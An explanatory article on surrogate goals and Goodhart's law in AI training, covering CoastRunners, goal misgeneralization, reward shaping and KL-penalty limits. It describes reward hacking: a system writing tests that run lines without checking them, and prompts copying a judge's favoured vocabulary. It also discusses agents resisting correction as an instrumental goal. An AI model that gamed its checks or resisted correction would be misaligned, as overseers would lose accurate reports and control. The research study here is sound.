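# Surrogate Goals: What Happens When Agents Pursue a Substitute for the Intended Objective

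## What a surrogate goal is

A surrogate goal is an objective that an agent pursues instead of, or alongside, the one intended for it. For example, a school sets an exam because it wants its pupils to learn, but a pupil who crams for the mark and forgets the material by summer has pursued the surrogate. Economists and management scholars have long written about such substitutions in firms and public offices. Surrogate goals also matter in artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers build many AI systems by giving them a number to increase, and that number is rarely what the engineers want.

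The standard example comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats around a course. In 2016, the AI company OpenAI was training software agents on this and other games. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon, where it circled and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The example is simple enough to examine in detail, though it is ten years old and no guide to what AI can do now.

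### Agents, principals and three kinds of surrogate

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) uses "agent" for anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walk up to a crosswalk does better to assume that the person wants to cross than to work out where each leg movement will lead. Companies, governments and AI systems can also be agents, and a robot can be treated as an agent while it works and as a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. The definition doesn't require feelings, so "the agent wants points" is shorthand for a prediction about what the agent will do.

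The principal is whoever hands a task to an agent, and the intended objective is what the principal wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Delegation is useful because the agent has more time, skill or knowledge than the principal. For the same reason, the principal has to leave the agent some freedom, and that freedom causes harm when their goals differ. Writers on AI also apply these terms to natural selection. It has no intentions, so they treat what it selects for, the passing on of genes, as the intended objective.

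An assigned surrogate, or proxy, is a measurable stand-in that the principal gives the agent as its target. The CoastRunners score was one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) retells an older case from Hanoi, where French colonial officials trying to get rid of rats in 1902 paid a reward for every tail. Rats without tails soon appeared around the city because residents had cut off the tails and let the animals live, perhaps to keep up the supply.

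A learned surrogate is a goal that an agent acquires because pursuing it was useful during training or evolution, or, for a person, in the course of a life. Money is the everyday example. No child begins life wanting it, but it buys other things, and many adults end up wanting more of it with nothing particular to spend it on. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar result in a simple computer game. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster ran into it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. The agent trained on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. When it then played for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, at the expense of apples.

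A protective surrogate is an extra goal that its owner does not care about but adds so that threats will target it. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, imagine a businessman, Bob, who leaves some decisions to an AI agent. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he retreats from the local market. If Bob has told his agent to mind $100 being burned exactly as much as he minds $100 of such advertising, Alice can threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob loses nothing if she does.

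"Surrogate goal" therefore has two established uses. In teaching material on language models, such as 1Cademy's *Surrogate Objectives in AI Alignment*, it means a measurable stand-in for a more complex objective. In writing on threats and bargaining, it means only the decoy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the decoy idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann named it a year later in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. Both uses fit the general sense of an objective that an agent pursues in place of the intended one or in addition to it.

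### Training, reward and the grader

A modern AI model is essentially a very large formula, often with billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output for a given input. Training automatically adjusts these numbers until the outputs do well on some measure. In reinforcement learning, the method used to train the boat, that measure is a numerical reward. After the model acts, it receives a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make behavior that preceded high rewards more likely and behavior that preceded low rewards less likely.

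A grader produces the number. In CoastRunners it was the game's score counter. For a chatbot it may be a person who compares two answers, a program that tests the model's code, or a second model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains that developers usually first train a model on enormous datasets to imitate human language and reasoning, then use feedback and rewards to push it towards outputs that seem more helpful. Developers can only reward outputs for seeming helpful, because a grader can only score what is visible to it.

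Optimisation pressure is how hard an agent searches for high values of its target, or how hard training selects for them. An agent that tries ten million routes round a course and keeps the best is under much more pressure than one that tries ten, and is far more likely to find a route that scores well without doing what the designer intended, if one exists. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats both planning and learning as searches of this kind. Neither normally reaches the best possible answer, but both get closer to it as developers use more computing power.

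### A bad target and a badly learned one

Trainers use reward to change a model, but training doesn't guarantee that the finished model will pursue that reward, let alone what the designers intended. A surrogate can therefore enter at two points, when the designers choose a reward and when the model learns a goal from training.

The boat-race agent learned to raise its score very well, but people had chosen a score that was a poor substitute for racing. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned the wrong behaviour even though its reward was correct. It moved about a three-dimensional world and earned reward only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, which it did not know beforehand. During training, a bot that knew the order went ahead of it, and the agent learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that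 bot too, skilfully getting past all the obstacles while its reward became more and more negative. It could observe its running reward, and it would have done better by standing still.

In another test, the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck near the edge of the map. They count a failure as pursuit of a wrong goal only if the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting and its behaviour fits some other goal, so they do not count this one. These criteria concern only behaviour and do not require the model to contain any representation of a goal.

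*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that developers should expect trouble at both points, because the objective they write down is usually a proxy for their intent, and errors of approximation, estimation and optimisation keep training from fully achieving even that objective. This is right, but an error alone is not a surrogate goal. The agent with the inverted view, for example, failed without pursuing any other goal.

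The distinction affects which repairs make sense. OpenAI could have changed what it rewarded or shown its agent how people race. The shield collector didn't need a new scoring rule, because the existing one had never rewarded collecting shields. When Shah and colleagues lengthened the training games to 100 steps, so that the agent encountered stretches without monsters, it behaved almost exactly like one trained on the full 200 steps.

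### Why anyone uses a substitute

Principals often give agents a surrogate goal because they cannot observe the real objective. A hospital that wants to offer extra care to the patients at greatest risk cannot observe their future illnesses, but it can look at last year's bills. Hendrycks and colleagues describe software that relied partly on health costs to assess risk. Less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so the software gave the same risk level to a white patient and a considerably sicker black patient. It flagged fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. Employers face a milder form of the problem when they cannot tell how well an employee has used the discretion they gave him.

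Sometimes the real objective is easy to observe, but the result arrives too late to learn from. Booth, Knox and colleagues point out that a measure that matches a task exactly is often sparse. It might give 1 for success and 0 for everything else, so a learner that has never succeeded sees only zeros and gets no hint about what to try next. Designers therefore substitute a reward that arrives more often, which they usually find by trial and error. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a player must make a long series of correct moves to find keys before leaving a level. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that it helps to reward an agent there for something like curiosity, meaning for encountering sights it could not predict. It adds that, more generally, agents that pursue a stand-in with quick feedback have an advantage over agents that wait for the true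 result. Delay can therefore produce learned surrogates that no designer chose.

Surrogate goals are also used because checking the intended objective directly can take too much time or computing power. A chess program could in principle judge a position by following every line of play to the end of the game, but no computer is fast enough, so programs estimate. People who oversee AI systems also have limited time and computing power, and they can monitor only some aspects of a system at once. No company can have an expert spend a day on each of the millions of answers that a model gives in training, so a hurried rater or another model judges them instead.

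Principals also have some objectives they cannot state. Korinek and Balwit give the example of the instruction to "make us happy", which might mean moment-to-moment pleasure or satisfaction with life as a whole. People who give this instruction may not know which they mean.

### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of what can go wrong comes from central banking. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each picked the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,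 2018) gives this wording as the original. The usual version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about audits of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997). *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted unsigned on a blog, describes the Sydney remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" with only limited observation behind it. The law began as a rule of thumb, and how far it holds is still disputed.

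### Where the views part

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about whether a surrogate goal is enough to explain why a system would act against its makers. Their disagreement is about three questions.

Pursuing a surrogate goal can still achieve the intended objective. If the targets in CoastRunners had stood only along the racing line and never reappeared, a boat might well have earned the best score by completing the course.

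An agent cares about the difference between the surrogate and the intended objective if it can tell them apart and bases its actions on that knowledge. Caring in this sense doesn't require feelings. The residents of Hanoi knew that the officials wanted dead rats, and cut off the tails anyway. The boat's agent learned only from the game and had no way of knowing that people expected a race. A language model that has read much of what people have written about their wishes does have information about what they want, and experiments are needed to find out what it does with that information.

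An agent pursuing a surrogate goal may have reason to resist correction. A man in Hanoi who lived off the reward for rat tails had reason to keep officials from cancelling it. The boat had no such reason, because none of its available moves could affect whether OpenAI rewrote the score or stopped the program. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* makes the general point that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an AI agent may come to protect itself as an instrumental goal, one it pursues only because it serves another. This can happen only if the agent can foresee the correction and has some means of preventing it, and if its goal reaches far enough into the future for resistance to help achieve it.

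## The view that every substitute fails if it is pushed hard enough

Many writers on AI safety think that a surrogate goal stops serving the intended objective if an agent optimises it hard enough. A higher score usually comes with a better result when optimisation pressure is light, which is why people chose the measure. As the pressure increases, the agent reaches options that nobody was thinking of when they chose it, and the options with the highest scores may be bad ones. On this view, a hard enough search can cause the failure even if the agent isn't hostile and doesn't know what its principal wanted.

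### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures into four mechanisms, the simplest of which they call regressional. A measure is often the real objective plus some noise, so anyone who picks the highest measured values also picks a lot of noise. Suppose a university admits the ten applicants with the best exam marks out of ten thousand. They are probably good students, but most probably also had a lucky day, and their average would drop on a second exam. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that no inexact measure can avoid this. The failure is mild, though, because in their model the chosen applicants are still better than the rest.

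Extremal failure happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down outside it. A wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so someone who estimates damage from its readings will underestimate it in the worst storms. Optimisation makes this more likely because it pushes towards extreme values, where nobody has checked the measure. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a developer who asks an AI system for the highest possible test coverage, which is the share of a program's lines that automatic tests run. The system writes tests that run the lines without checking whether they work.

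In causal failure, the principal's own action breaks the link between measure and objective. A planner who chooses sites for windmills from a model of wind speeds may find that the windmills slow the wind. More crudely, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by changing them in the register. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports a similar case in a language model system. A change to the system's written instructions raised its pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new wording copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

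Adversarial failure requires a second agent with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. The bounty on rat tails in Hanoi went wrong in much the same way.

The four mechanisms often occur together but require different conditions. Selecting hard on a measure is enough to cause regressional and extremal failure, even if nobody intervenes in the system or tries to cheat.

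### Searching for mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, coined the name "Goodhart's Curse" for what happens when a powerful agent maximises a proxy. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work, explains it with an auction. The item is worth exactly $10 to every bidder, and each bids $10 plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. The bids are right on average, but the winner probably bid too much.

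A single agent has the same problem when it chooses among many options by estimating their value. In Arbital's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are typically off by about $2. Five other actions each lose $20, but its estimates of those are typically off by about $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten. Adding more options makes this worse because the largest error grows.

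Yudkowsky claims that when an AI system maximises a proxy, the proxy is unusually likely to overrate the options that score best, even if it is right on average. The system looks for high scores, and some scores are high because the proxy is wrong. A more capable system searches more options and can exploit smaller flaws, so a mistake in the objective that did no harm in a weak system could ruin the results of a strong one.

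Developers have reason to expect such flaws in the graders they use for language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that a grader has to compress truthfulness, tone, safety and much else into one number, so very different answers can get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one may score equally well. If fabrication takes less computation, training will tend to push the model towards it.

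Yudkowsky argues that the problem can remain even if the AI treats its objective as an uncertain estimate of what people value and is cautious wherever it is unsure. Someone still has to define what the AI is estimating, and that definition may also be wrong. Suppose the designers define human values as whatever human brains want most. While the AI knows little about brains, it is unsure what they want most and takes people's protests as evidence. Later it examines a brain in detail and concludes that giving people heroin fits the definition best. It is no longer uncertain, so it has no reason to be cautious or to learn anything from people shouting "stop".

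The Arbital entry acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies. Garrabrant gave a counterexample in which the proxy and the objective are positively correlated and both follow a bell curve. Choosing the highest proxy value is then still the best way to get a high value of the objective, and will probably get a very high one. That value is lower than the proxy score would suggest, but optimising harder doesn't reduce it. Noise alone is therefore not enough to show that hard optimisation does harm, because there must also be some reason for the objective to fall.

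### What the proxy leaves out

Scarcity is one such reason. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world. The person's utility, a number for how good a state of the world is for them, rises with each feature. A robot acts for this person, but its proxy covers only J of the features, where J is smaller than L. A resource constraint limits how high the features can be in combination, and each feature has a minimum value.

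Once the robot has used up any spare resources, it can raise a feature in its proxy only by lowering another feature. Lowering one that the proxy omits doesn't reduce the robot's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles into a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it further and score higher.

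A small example shows how pursuing a substitute can help at first and do harm later. Suppose there are two features, x and y, with x + y = 10, and utility is U = ln x + ln y. The logarithms mean that each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before. For instance, x could be someone's daily hours of paid work and y the hours left for everything else, while an assistant arranges their diary to maximise x alone.

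| x (the proxy) | y | U = ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

From x = 2 to x = 5, the proxy and utility rise together, so anyone who saw only this range would conclude that the proxy works. Increasing x adds utility at a rate of 1/x, while the resulting decrease in y reduces utility at a rate of 1/y. The gain exceeds the loss until x reaches 5, after which the loss is larger. The last step in the table raises the proxy by 11% and lowers utility by 4.5, more than twice what the person had gained or lost at any point before. As y approaches zero, utility falls without limit.

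Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state two conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to drive utility below any given level. The first is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Precisely, for every level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Given some technical assumptions, this holds if the utility gained per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as a feature grows. If it does not hold, there is some incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

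The other condition is that at least one omitted feature must be able to fall low enough. In the example, suppose that y cannot fall below 3 because the law limits working hours. The assistant then has to stop at x = 7, where utility is 3.04. This is below the maximum of 3.22 but above the starting value of 2.77, so the person is better off even though the assistant has maximised an incomplete proxy as far as it can.

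The paper also applies the model to a content recommendation service. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but well-being is extremely hard to measure. They give the system revenue and engagement quality as its proxy. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with every other pair of features.

The paper's main remedy is to change the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, the person looks at the state of the world and gives the robot a new proxy made up of the features that currently provide the most utility for the resources they use. In the example, when x = 2, a little more x is worth four times as much as a little more y, so x is a good proxy for now. When x = 5, they are worth the same, and the person should switch the robot off.

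This works only if the robot is slow compared with the person's reviews. An assistant that went from x = 2 to x = 9.99 before the first review would already have done the damage. The robot also must not destroy omitted features for trivial gains. If it might, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. It must also not interfere with the person changing the proxy, and according to some later arguments about AI, developers can't count on this.

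A different remedy is to forbid the robot from changing any feature that its proxy omits. In the example this would be safe but useless, because y would stay at 8 and x at 2. It would also be hard to enforce, because nobody has thought to list some of the omitted features. The model is strong evidence against giving a powerful optimiser one incomplete proxy and leaving it alone, but it also provides a way to use incomplete proxies safely.

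### Why no shortcut is completely safe

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a designer could avoid all this supervision by finding a simple proxy that never misleads. A policy is a complete rule for how the agent acts in each situation. They call two reward functions hackable if some switch from one policy to another raises the first reward and lowers the second. Otherwise the two are unhackable, and a switch that raises the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

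Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, because leaving out one room is never enough to reverse a ranking.

That changes if the robot can also choose at random what to clean. One policy is to clean only the attic, which is worth 1 by either measure. Another is to clean the kitchen every day and the attic on nine days out of ten, chosen at random. The second policy scores 0.9 on the proxy but is worth 1.9 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

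Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may involve chance), every proxy can be hacked except in two uninteresting cases. In the first, either the proxy or the intended reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value. In the second, the two rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. These cases are uninteresting because a trivial proxy gives the agent nothing to aim for, and an equivalent one doesn't simplify the objective.

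The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore gives a direction in the same space, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. If two reward functions point in different directions, some small step raises the total for one and lowers it for the other. Policies that involve chance fill a solid region, so an agent that starts inside it can take that step. The step is impossible only if both reward functions point the same way, which makes them equivalent, or if one has no direction, which makes it trivial.

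Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because these also fill a solid region. But a finite list of policies has gaps between the points, and useful unhackable proxies always exist for it, apart from one degenerate case that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later identified. That paper also extends the main result to agents with the right reward but an imperfect model of how the world responds to their actions. Over a large set of policies, such an agent will also rank some pair in the wrong order, unless its model is trivial or equivalent to the true one in the same sense.

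These theorems concern whether a misranked pair of policies exists. The view in this section needs much more than that, because an agent may never move from the better policy to the worse one. A cleaning robot that fully maximises the proxy for attic and bedroom will clean both every day, and the owner gets at least two thirds of the possible value however hard the robot optimises. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. An inaccurate proxy need not be hackable either. Wahi gives the example of a score equal to the true reward plus a constant, which is wrong about every answer but still ranks them all correctly.

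### Can anyone find the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* uses this reasoning to make a recommendation to developers of general-purpose AI. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the effect of strong optimisation on the gap between developers' intent and a trained model's behaviour depends on how common very large errors are. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general can go wrong in any of the many respects its proxy leaves open, and therefore treats the harmful outcome as a plausible default.

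The paper next argues that "the Goodhart breaking point cannot be located ex ante" (beforehand). Nobody can write the true goal as a formula, or therefore calculate how the errors are distributed or when they will dominate. The paper also predicts that capable agents will resist correction, which would make going past that point irreversible. It concludes that developers need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. They could stop training early, leaving a safety margin, or restrict the model's capacity so that it cannot improve beyond a certain level.

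The claim about the breaking point is the weakest part of this argument. People can often recognise a good result without being able to write down what makes it good, and a sample of such judgments may be enough to show where results start to get worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a simple form of optimisation in which a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is chosen. Under the paper's assumptions, as n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once. The paper's method finds this turning point from a single batch of answers that have both proxy scores and true scores. In the experiments with trained graders, however, the "true" scores came from another AI model trained on human preferences, so the method located the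 point where the proxy diverged from a better proxy.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a safe point to stop training, based on an upper limit on how far the proxy differs from the true reward. Developers would have to know that limit to use the method.

*SimHack* (2026) tests the claim more directly by trying to predict, before a training run begins, the step at which at least half of the model's attempts will exploit the grader. *Take Goodhart Seriously* rules out this kind of forecast. The starting model does not provide enough information for the prediction, because a model that rarely cheats at first may discover an exploit during training and quickly come to rely on it. The method therefore also learns from other training runs, called reference runs. It works only if someone can recognise the cheating in the reference runs and those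 runs are a good guide to the new one.

That second requirement may be hard to meet. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the onset of cheating varied substantially with the kind of bias in the grader. A developer who knows when models begin to exploit one flaw may therefore know little about when they will begin to exploit another.

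Developers may not need a forecast before training if they get enough warning during it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a measure, taken by probing a model during training, that rises before cheating becomes frequent. Some saved versions of the model cheated less than 5% of the time but scored high on this measure. Twenty training steps later, the cheating rate was 37%. For versions that already cheated 15 to 30% of the time but scored low on the measure, the later rate was only 25%. However, the researchers identified cheating answers with a second, more reliable reward, which developers often lack.

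Developers can therefore sometimes estimate the breaking point. The claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* is most convincing where the true result arrives years later, or where the model finds an exploit that no one can recognise. But its own remedy is also hard to apply in those cases. A safety margin is a distance from the breaking point, so developers who have no idea where that point lies cannot tell whether they have stopped short of it. They face the same problem when setting a cap on the model's capacity. If they know enough to choose a sensible margin, they can locate the point at least roughly. A limit on optimisation is easier to defend on the grounds that such estimates are uncertain and overshooting could be irreversible.

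## The view that failure depends on conditions that can be checked

Other researchers think that whether hard optimisation ruins a substitute depends on the proxy, its errors and the agent pursuing it, and that designers can check some of these in advance. Under the right conditions, a surrogate goal is harmless and can even serve the designer better than the real objective would. But each guarantee requires different information, some of which is much easier to get than the rest.

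### Bonuses that cannot mislead

When a reward arrives too rarely to learn from, designers often add bonuses for progress. This is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that must travel through four positions in a row to reach a goal. Each move between positions costs 1 point, and the last move, into the goal, earns 100, so the best route from the first position is worth 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal, moving forward between positions earns 2 points and moving back still costs 1. The agent then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it has no reason to finish if it can do this forever.

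Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. As Klassen recounts, they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

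F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward counts when it comes one step later. If γ = 1, the bonus is the rise in potential. In the bicycle example, the four positions could have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9. A move forward then adds 3 points and a move back takes 3 away, so going back and forth loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Every route from the first position to the goal gains exactly 9 points from the bonus. The best route's total rises from 97 to 106, and the total for a route with one pointless detour rises from 95 to 104.

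The same cancellation happens in general. Over two moves, from s₀ to s₁ to s₂, the total bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the middle state cancels. On a longer path, every potential cancels except the first and the last. The last either shrinks to zero through discounting or is the same for every route because they all end at the goal. The bonus therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

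Skalse and colleagues' theorem has an exception for proxies that rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Potential-based reward shaping produces such a proxy, which is no simpler than the true reward but can be much easier to learn from.

Only this form of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, though some others do so in particular environments. Badly wrong potentials may slow learning, but they don't change the best policy. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that a learner given these bonuses makes the same updates as one that gets no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its estimates of how good each action is. The bonuses therefore act like initial estimates that the learner corrects with experience.

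A useful potential is a rough estimate of how much reward the agent can still earn from a given state. Klassen describes a grid on which the agent loses 1 point per step and each attempted move succeeds 80% of the time. An agent eight squares from the goal needs about 8/0.8 = 10 steps, so −10 is a reasonable potential. Designers can often make estimates like this. The ideal potential is the exact value of each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved the task. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based bonuses than with ordinary ones, although the potential-based bonuses were easier to tune because their exact size mattered less.

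The guarantee applies to whatever reward the designer started with, even if that reward is wrong. Adding potentials to the CoastRunners score would have left circling in the lagoon as good a strategy as before. If OpenAI had rewarded only finishing the race, it could have used distance along the course as the potential. Circling would then have earned nothing, because the boat kept returning to the same place.

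### When a different reward works better

If a limited agent can't find the best policy, it may do better with a reward that isn't equivalent to the designer's. Suppose a delivery robot plans three moves ahead and earns a point for each parcel it collects. If the nearest parcel is six moves away, every plan it considers scores zero, so it has no reason to prefer any direction. A small bonus for entering rooms it hasn't visited lately would make it search and collect more parcels.

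Designers usually use one reward function both to judge an agent's results and to guide its behaviour. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat these as separate jobs. In their optimal reward problem, the designer keeps the real objective for judging and looks for the guiding reward that leads to the best results:

R* = the reward R that maximises E[designer's score | the agent is guided by R].

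E is the average over the environments the agent might face. If the real objective is one of the candidates, the best guiding reward does at least as well as the real objective.

In one of their experiments, a simulated agent lived on a small grid with two boxes, and the researchers judged it by how often it ate. In one version, the boxes contained no food during the first half of the agent's life, so an agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from in that time. The researchers tried many reward functions and found that the best ones also rewarded opening boxes, which was a surrogate goal. Agents with these reward functions learned to open boxes while the boxes were still empty, and once food appeared, they ate more than agents rewarded only for eating.

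Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that a well-chosen reward helps by making up for the agent's limits. An agent that could plan perfectly and knew its environment would gain nothing from a reward that differed from the intended objective. A good surrogate may therefore stop being good when the agent improves. If the delivery robot could plan ten moves ahead, it would find the parcel without the bonus, which might then send it on detours through empty rooms.

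To find the best guiding reward, a designer has to know how well agents do on the real objective in conditions like those they will work in. This is easy in a simulation where the objective is meals eaten, but much harder when the objective is a patient's health in ten years. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a way to adjust the reward step by step while the agent is running, so the designer doesn't need to find a good one beforehand. The method still requires scoring the agent by the designer's objective as it runs.

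### How the errors are distributed

If the real objective is hard to measure, the designer has to rely on a score that contains errors. Suppose an option's score is U = V + E, where V is its true value and E is the error. How much true value does an option with a very high score have?

Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, start with the familiar bell curve, or normal distribution. If V and E are both normal with an average of zero, the expected true value of an option with score t is

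E[V | U = t] = t · Cov(U, V) / Var(U).

Var(U) is the variance of the score, and Cov(U, V) is its covariance with the true value, which measures how much the two vary together. If V and E are independent and each has a variance of 1, then Cov(U, V) = 1 and Var(U) = 2. An option that scores 4 therefore has an expected true value of 2. The other half of the score is expected to come from E, but, as in Garrabrant's counterexample, a higher score still means a higher expected true value.

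The result depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. The standard Cauchy distribution, for example, is bell-shaped like the standard normal, but about one in sixteen of its values is more than 10 away from the centre. With the standard normal, that practically never happens. The table shows the expected true value at different scores when V is normal and E is either normal or Cauchy.

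| Selected score | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.1 |

With Cauchy errors, selecting a moderately high score helps, but selecting an extreme one is hardly better than choosing at random.

The reason is that a high score can come from two moderate values or from one very large value. With two normal distributions, a score of 4 made up of V = 2 and E = 2 is about 55 times as likely as one made up of V = 0 and E = 4, because one very large value is much rarer than two moderate ones. With heavy tails, a single very large value is the more likely explanation. If large errors are also sufficiently more common than large true values, the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

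Thomas and Kwa call this "catastrophic Goodhart". One reader objected to the name because the result is no worse than not optimising at all. The objection is fair, since selecting high scores cannot push the expected value below average as long as errors are independent of true value. Thomas and Kwa replied that they meant the name to echo the technical term "catastrophic forgetting", and that for an AI developer it would be bad enough if safety training achieved nothing.

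### Penalties for straying from a base model

This matters for a common safeguard in training language models. Developers start with a base policy, which is the model's behaviour before this stage of training, and penalise the model for moving too far from it. The model is trained to maximise its average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the base policy gives an output x the probability Q(x) and the new policy gives it P(x), the divergence is

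KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

It is zero if the policies are identical. The hope is that the grader is reliable for outputs like the base model's, so a model that stays close to the base model will not produce outputs that the grader misjudges.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if errors are heavy-tailed. Some policy can reach any chosen score while staying within any limit on divergence from the base model, however small. It behaves almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally produces an output whose score is enormously inflated by error.

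For example, suppose the base model's chance of an output scoring above t is 1/t³. If a new policy produced outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, the average score would rise by about 15 and the divergence would be 0.15. If it instead produced outputs scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average score would rise by about the same amount, but the divergence would be just 0.0003. If the chance of exceeding t were e⁻ᵗ, which is not heavy-tailed, the divergence would be about 10 in both cases.

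Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty lets true value rise as high as one likes. They examined two openly available graders to see which case was more realistic. In one test, they had a language model write 16,000 short texts, and the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best one 1% of the time would have had a divergence of more than 13, while its average score would have risen by less than 0.03.

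This evidence is encouraging but limited. Both graders were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. More importantly, the researchers measured the distribution of scores, while the theorem is about errors. To measure errors, a developer also needs the true value of the outputs, including the extreme ones, which are the hardest to judge.

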